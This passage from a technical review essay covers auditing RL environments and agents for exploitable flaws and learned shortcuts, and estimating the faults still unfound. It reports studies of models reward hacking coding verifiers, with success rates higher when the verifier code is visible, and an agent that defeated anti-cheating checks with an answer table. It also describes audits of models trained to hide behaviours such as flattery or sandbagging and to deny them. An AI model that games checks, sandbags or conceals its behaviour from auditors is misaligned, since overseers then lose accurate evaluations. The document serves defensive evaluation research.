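3. A solver attempts the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver still passes.

The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. It can block only the exploits the hacker finds, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. Letting the hacker read the verifier's code helps it find more. On one task, hackers with the code twice used an exploit that had not appeared in 49 attempts without it. Repairs can also cause honest attempts to fail. On 77 tasks, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%.

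Zeng and colleagues improved the loop and moved the verifier to a separate workspace that the agent can't modify. They used a fairly weak model to repair 102 tasks, then tested the repairs with stronger ones. Without hints, Claude Opus 5's rate of successful cheating fell from 69.9% of attempts to 12.1%, while its success at honest work barely changed. But when Opus 5 could read the verifier's code, it still cheated successfully in 63.1% of attempts. It did so at least once on 71.6% of the tasks, compared with 17.6% without the code or hints.

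### Why a stronger agent finds more

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of weaker and stronger attackers. Rajan asked two models to write faulty repairs that would pass the tests for 49 real software bugs. He ran each passing repair beside the known correct one and counted a task as exploitable if the two behaved differently on some input.

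Claude Sonnet 4 exploited 22.4% of the tasks, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs. A difference in behaviour may be harmless, so Rajan also calculated the rates using only differences on inputs that the bug report described, which lowered them to 8.2% and 21.8%. By either measure, the stronger model exploited about 2.6 times as many tasks.

Both attackers had seen part of the correct repair, labelled as the answer to avoid. Without this help, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%, and 31% of its passing "exploits" were the correct repair. An audit that counted every passing attempt as cheating would have misclassified those.

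Rajan also checked repairs that had already earned reward and entered a coding model's training data. Of 873 such repairs, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct repair on a case in the bug report, and a language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. In a second training set, the share judged wrong was 5.4%. No person labelled these cases, and other language-model reviews of the first set put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%. The check was broken because its tests were too weak, and training had rewarded the repairs that passed.

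SWE-bench Pro V2, a collection of coding tasks, still had many flaws after extensive repair. Engineers spent 404 hours on it and repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks. Rajan then used Sonnet 5.5 to attack a sample of 100 tasks, making one attempt with the tests visible and one with them hidden, and found 23 exploitable.

Some exploits take skill. One Avalon agent built a table of answers that still worked after the environment altered its test programs to catch such tables. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) also found that reasoning models took shortcuts more often on more complex tasks and when they used more computation to answer.

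Training also gives an agent more chances to find an exploit than screening does. An exploit that turns up in one episode in 1,000 has a 0.4% chance of appearing in four screening attempts and a 63% chance of appearing in 1,000 training episodes. Once the exploit earns reward, training makes the agent more likely to repeat it, so it can become common enough for auditors to notice. This helps explain why Zarov and colleagues first found many kinds of flaw in training episodes rather than by reading code. But the hack agent in *MiMo-V2.6* found exploits that had not turned up in training, probably because it was looking for them, so developers have good reason to use both methods.

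### Tool calls tied to an irrelevant tag

Yang and colleagues planted a web-index tag in factual training questions, and the tag later prompted needless searches on mathematics problems. This is the closest case to a regularity in a level generator. No individual training question was faulty, and the link between the tag and the useful tool existed only across the whole set.

In a further test, they used an instruction about how to format the answer as the cue, and varied how reliably it went with factual questions. When the cue appeared only on factual questions in training, it later raised needless searches on advanced mathematics problems by 21.7 percentage points. When 10% or 20% of the training questions with the cue were mathematics problems, the increase was about 12 points. At 30% or more, it was at most 2.1 points.

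The habit therefore survived when one in five training questions with the cue broke the pattern, whereas randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels was enough to remove most of the habit in CoinRun. The search habit probably survived because a needless search rarely reduces the agent's reward, so the exceptions did little to discourage it. The exact threshold is uncertain because Yang and colleagues trained one small model once at each setting, for only 30 steps.

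They penalised the needless calls directly. A language model judged whether a competent model could answer the question without the tool, and each unnecessary call incurred a penalty half the size of the reward for a correct answer. With this penalty, searches on school problems with the web-index tag fell from 40.1% to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. The method didn't require identifying the tag as relevant, but the designers had to know that tool calls were worth checking.

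Designers can also remove cues from the generator in advance. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a generator of logic problems that uses random names, shuffles the order of statements and answers, and chooses at random which premise to corrupt. These precautions are sensible, but each addresses a cue the designers had already thought of.

### Acting without a task

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied an unintended regularity. In many text-based environments, a model can often predict the right action from the situation without checking what the user asked for. For example, an agent that has picked up a book and walked to a shelf is probably about to put the book there.

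Liu and colleagues took situations from recorded episodes in three environments, replaced the task description with "xxxx", and told the models they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6 Sol acted anyway in 81.3% of responses in a household environment, 36.7% in a science laboratory and 94.6% in an online shop. In the household environment, it acted in 99.7% of responses when the situation suggested a specific next step and in 28.9% when it left a choice open.

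These results don't show where GPT-5.6 Sol got the habit, so Liu and colleagues also trained seven smaller models on recorded episodes with complete task descriptions. As training progressed, the models generally attended less to the task and more to the current situation. When the researchers substituted a task for which the recorded action was wrong, the models in most settings repeated that action more often after longer training. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the one model they tested it on.

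Liu and colleagues exposed this change in the models by altering the task and keeping everything else the same. An audit before training could not have observed it. Reading the episodes one at a time would not have revealed it either, because the recorded actions suited their original tasks. Liu and colleagues then added a penalty that applied whenever changing the task affected a model's predictions less than it had before training. For one model, the penalty raised average success on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5% to 47.6%. Neither the test nor the penalty required a list of the cues the models were following.

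## How much remains unfound before deployment

Zhong and colleagues' repair loop for agent environments ends when the hacker fails three times in a row, which is weak evidence that little remains to be found. If attempts are independent, a hacker that succeeds 63% of the time will still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time, so the stopping rule excludes only success rates above 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. Premise 5 requires that little remains to be found when the search stops.

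### The rule of three

The same calculation works for levels, where an agent with failure rate $p$ passes $n$ random ones with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three. If an agent passes 3,000 random levels, its failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on the use. An agent that plays a million levels could still fail 1,000 times. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which a single accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300 million test miles without an accident to be confident that the car was worth deploying.

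The rule also can't rank agents that have never failed. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of their humanoid agent from different stages of training, and 36 of them never failed in random testing. Their failure predictor soon identified the weaker ones, and the version selected using it was more than three times as reliable as the one selected using random testing.

The most important limit is that the bound applies only to levels drawn in the same way. The corner-seeking mouse would pass 3,000 levels from its generator, and its failure rate there really is below 0.1%. It can still fail on 94% of the 600 levels in the level space. A tester can carry the bound over to deployment only by knowing how different deployment is. Suppose no level comes up more than $w$ times as often in deployment as in the generator, and let $f(\theta)$ be the agent's chance of failing on level $\theta$.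 Then

$$\sum_\theta P_{\text{deploy}}(\theta)f(\theta)\;\le\;w\sum_\theta P_{\text{gen}}(\theta)f(\theta).$$

With $w=10$, a bound of 0.1% becomes 1%. If deployment includes a level that the generator never makes, no finite $w$ is large enough, so random testing gives no bound.

### Failures of a new kind

Suppose random testing has produced 200 failures, a tester has clustered them by kind, and four kinds have appeared only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next failure will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures, which here is 4/200, or 2%.

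To see why this works, let $p_i$ be the share of all failures that belong to kind $i$. In a sample of $n$ failures, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once is $\sum_i n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Dividing by $n$ leaves

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1},$$

which is exactly the probability that the last failure in the sample belonged to a kind that had not appeared before. The tester doesn't need to know how many kinds exist.

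*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this method to software testing from ecology, where biologists use it to estimate how much of a rain forest's insect life they have missed. In software testing, the residual risk is the chance that the next test reveals an undiscovered bug. The equivalent for an agent is the share of random levels that end in failure multiplied by the share of failures that are of a new kind. If these are 1% and 2%, one random level in 5,000 would reveal a new kind of failure.

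The 2% doesn't show how many kinds remain, because it could be one kind that makes up 2% of failures or a hundred that each make up 0.02%. The figure is rough, since chance could easily have produced two single-member clusters or seven. It also depends on how finely the tester groups the failures. In ProbeAgent's grouping, 361 of 1,244 failures were each in a group of their own, which would put the chance of a new kind at 29%. Coarser grouping of the same failures would have given a lower figure.

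A tester who has seen no failures can count new kinds of behaviour instead. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, do this for programs by recording which pieces of code each test runs. The chance that the next test runs new code is an upper bound on the chance that it triggers a new bug. But one unusual run can contain many rare events. In their example, the hundredth test enters a long, unvisited branch, and the number of pieces of code seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The usual estimate divides that number by the 100 tests and gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Their correction counts the tests that run at least one such piece of code. There are three, so the corrected estimate is 3%.

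On eight real programs, the correction reduced the median error to about a fifth. In four programs with real crashes, the corrected risk estimate was still roughly 40 to 350 times too high. Overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it, but for learned shortcuts the bound can underestimate the risk. For example, a mouse that runs to its usual corner when the cheese is elsewhere is failing in a new way, but a tester who recorded only its movements would not see any new behavior.

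### Searches that adapt

Good-Turing estimates assume that every sample comes independently from the same distribution. A search that creates new levels by editing its best earlier ones breaks this assumption. Suppose the search finds one level with displaced cheese and makes 1,800 altered copies, all of which expose the same fault. The total rises from 200 failures to 2,000, but there are still only four single-member clusters, so the estimate drops from 2% to 0.2% even though the tester has learned nothing about any other fault.

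Böhme (2018) ran a fuzzer that keeps and alters useful inputs on six programs, for a total of 8.2 months, and found the standard estimates reasonably accurate despite this problem. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz concluded in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that such estimates substantially understate the risk. As the fuzzer collects useful inputs, its chance of reaching a particular error goes up, so the early part of the search is a poor guide to what comes later. An engineer who trusts the estimate may stop orders of magnitude too soon. Estimators designed for adaptive fuzzers aren't reliable yet either. Of the three that Lee and Böhme tested, one gave estimates that were on average at least 100 times too low for every program, and the other two gave estimates that were typically between 10 and 100 times too high.

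A tester can avoid the problem by separating the search for failures from the estimate. After the adaptive search has found as many failures as it can, a fixed procedure, such as applying 12 random edits to a random generated level, produces a fresh sample for the estimate. The overall failure rate can also be estimated with Uesato and colleagues' weights, which correct for the search selecting some levels more often than others, as long as every failing level has some chance of selection. Both estimates still apply only to one particular source of levels. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) makes the same point about security, where an estimate of residual risk covers only attackers whose resources are similar to the tester's or smaller, and it recommends that certificates state such conditions.

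### Planted regularities

Neither measure gives the share of a generator's regularities that a method has found, because nobody knows the total. Experimenters can create a known total by planting regularities themselves. Suppose they insert 20 into a generator, train an agent on it and run the method. If the method finds 14 of them, its estimated recall is 70%. If it also finds seven regularities that nobody planted, a recall of 70% suggests that the generator had ten unplanted regularities and that three remain unfound.

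With only 20 plants, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 46% to 88%, so the number remaining could be from one to eight. The tester also has to check that the agent learned the plants. If it learned only 15, the method found 14 of the 15 habits it could have found. Agents do sometimes fail to learn a regularity. Yang and colleagues' programming tags predicted the useful tool perfectly but had almost no effect on the agents.

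The opposite mistake is to count a real discovery as a false alarm because nobody planted it. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, avoid this by planting every fault. Their tool, SpotCheck, draws simple pictures of shapes and trains a network to detect whether a square is present. It mislabels the training pictures that have chosen combinations of features. The networks were about 99% accurate outside those combinations and almost always wrong inside them, so any other group of pictures that a blindspot discovery method reported was a false alarm.

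The conclusions about what makes faults easy or hard to find also held in experiments with 100,000 photographs, which is encouraging evidence that results carry over from artificial pictures to real ones. The experiments don't show whether results also carry over from faults that somebody chose to faults that nobody imagined.

A recall figure is an average over the patterns the experimenters planted. Suppose 12 of the 20 involved a single feature and eight involved a pair, and the method found all 12 of the former and two of the latter. If three quarters of the real regularities involve pairs, its recall on those would be

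$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.25\approx 0.44,$$

or 44%. Experimenters can report recall separately for each type of pattern, and they should, but nobody knows the right proportions for real generators. Some real regularities may belong to no type on the list.

Planted patterns are probably easier to find than ones that arise in training, because in most experiments on these methods, the people who planted the pattern also chose the tools. The edits that exposed the corner-seeking mouse at $\alpha=0$ worked because their designers already knew to move the cheese. Eyuboglu and colleagues defined their slices by concepts that already had labels, and Domino still found only 36% of them. When Adebayo and colleagues didn't tell the people judging a classifier what signal had been planted, no type of explanation was effective. Some maze agents learned to use brightness in the green channel, a cue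 nobody would have thought to plant.

How often an audit finds a planted pattern also depends on how experimenters plant it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. Averaged over the investigator's tools, at least one guess was right in 51.3% of runs when the models were trained on documents describing the behaviour. The rate fell to 22.2% for the same 14 behaviours when the models were trained on example conversations and more strongly against confessing.

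Which tools helped also depended on the recipe. The investigator succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest models when using the best tool, which prompted models to continue raw text. On the hardest models, no tool beat ordinary questioning by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some tools worked because planting a behaviour leaves traces. One planted behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company. The investigator rarely found it by asking questions. When a tool made the models write the user's side of the conversation, they wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, as in their training data. The investigator then succeeded in 14 or 15 runs out of 16. A habit that an agent picked up by accident over a whole training run may not leave such obvious traces. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that explicit planting may make their models easier to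 audit.

### Planted bugs and real bugs

Software testing offers the most direct comparison of planted and real faults. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers for more than 80 years of computing time on programs with planted bugs. Three of these programs also contained a total of 50 known real bugs. In those three, the fuzzers found 155 of the 204 planted bugs (76%) and none of the real ones.

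The comparison is less damning than it looks. Most of the real bugs produce a recognisable crash only when a memory checker is running, and the experiments didn't use one. In one program, 17 bugs needed command-line options that nobody had set. Improved fuzzers have since found three of the four known bugs in another program, though only occasionally.

The bugs' locations explain part of the gap. The main planting tool puts bugs beside the path that a sample input takes through a program, so 172 of the 204 planted bugs were at most one step from code that the fuzzers reached easily. Two of the real bugs could be detected without a memory checker, and to reach them a fuzzer had to pass through at least two functions outside the easily reached code. Planted regularities in levels may have a similar bias, since experimenters tend to plant patterns in features they know how to vary.

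The real bugs were also those left after years of heavy testing, during which developers had already fixed whatever was easy to find. A new level generator hasn't been through this, so a method might do better on its regularities than the software result suggests. But each round of searching and repair removes the easy ones, so a recall figure measured at the start will probably be too high for the regularities that remain.

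### Blind tests

Separate teams can at least keep the searchers from knowing the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test with language models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during an evaluation. A red team trained five models, two of which did worse on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three were decoys, and the red team could give any of the five odd habits, such as using double negatives, to cause false alarms. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had trained the models, and a referee enforced the rules.

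After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly, whereas tossing a coin for each model would average 2.5. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly labeled all three decoys as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

Several other techniques looked promising once the teams knew the answers, but Taylor and colleagues warn that this is not strong evidence that the techniques would have worked without that knowledge. The same warning applies to most of the experiments in this field. Accidental faults in a level generator may also be easier to find than the game suggests, because the red team was trying to win. Ten models, including five from a practice game, and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

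Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which three of four teams, searching blind, discovered that a language model had a hidden objective. They also point out that people can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. A detection program can be tested repeatedly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how a test team at NIST, the US standards institute, built collections of clean models and models with trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. Other teams submitted detection programs, and NIST ran them on models that it kept hidden from those teams.

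A blind test for level generators could borrow from all of these. One team would plant patterns in some generators and leave others clean, so that a method couldn't score well by always reporting a pattern. The searchers would commit to their edits, their way of describing failures and their stopping rule before receiving anything. Before the search began, a referee would confirm that the agents had learned the planted patterns.

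This would stop the searchers from choosing an edit to suit the pattern, but a person would still have thought up every pattern. The planters could have a program choose patterns at random from a very large set, including combinations of position, colour and timing that no person would think of. Even then, the set would be limited to what the program could express.

The alternative is to test methods on faults that nobody planted. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a few language models. Its method trains a small share of a model's weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already shows the behaviour in some unknown context should learn it more easily than one that doesn't.

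In an earlier search, other researchers found prompts that made the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the model's weights, the false claims reached 64% of the level produced by training all the weights, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. An auditor using the method has to suspect a behaviour but needn't know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

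For level generators, CLadder and the generator behind the partner-following agent could serve as natural test cases, provided that the searchers hadn't heard of them. But a collection of such cases would be biased, because it could contain only faults that somebody had found. Bundt and colleagues raise this objection to testing fuzzers on known bugs, because such tests may favour tools similar to those that found the bugs.

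### A regularity of the whole simulator

Suppose a simulator draws the cheese in yellow, and no seed, parameter or edit can make anything else yellow. A designer trains a robot mouse in this simulator, then sends it into real kitchens, some of which contain yellow sponges.

Compare two policies. $\pi_C$ goes to the cheese and $\pi_Y$ goes to whatever is yellow, and in every situation the simulator can produce, they choose the same action. For every level $\theta$ in the level space $\Theta$,

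$$V^R(\pi_C;\theta)=V^R(\pi_Y;\theta).$$

A cleverer choice of levels can't separate them. A tester chooses the first level before seeing any results, so the choice doesn't depend on which mouse is being tested. Both mice then produce the same results with the same probabilities, so the tester's next choice also has the same probabilities, and so on to the end of the search. If $T$ is any test based on behaviour in the simulator, it follows that

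$$P(T\text{ reports a fault}\mid\pi_Y)=P(T\text{ reports a fault}\mid\pi_C).$$

A test that flags the yellow-seeking mouse half the time will also flag the cheese-seeking mouse half the time. This applies to random testing, fuzzing, regret search and comparisons between generator versions that run in the same simulator. The theorem on worst-case regret still holds, but it covers only levels in $\Theta$. Planting regularities to measure a search's recall doesn't help either. A search can expose a planted regularity by breaking it only if the regularity can break somewhere in the simulator, so even 100% recall on such plants would be no evidence about regularities that never break there.

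Inspection is a partial exception, because two networks can behave identically but compute their actions differently. A person who could read the rule "go to yellow" in the mouse's policy might object to it, relying on knowledge of real kitchens that the simulator doesn't contain. A designer with the same knowledge could add a yellow sponge to the simulator, and an ordinary search could then expose the habit.

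A second simulator might include yellow objects, just as testing in three other simulators exposed weaknesses in a driving system trained in CARLA. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from real-world trials. If one kitchen in 20 has a yellow sponge in view, trials in 60 randomly chosen kitchens have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one kitchen in 10,000 does, the same chance requires about 30,000 kitchens, and a mouse will probably first encounter a yellow sponge after deployment.
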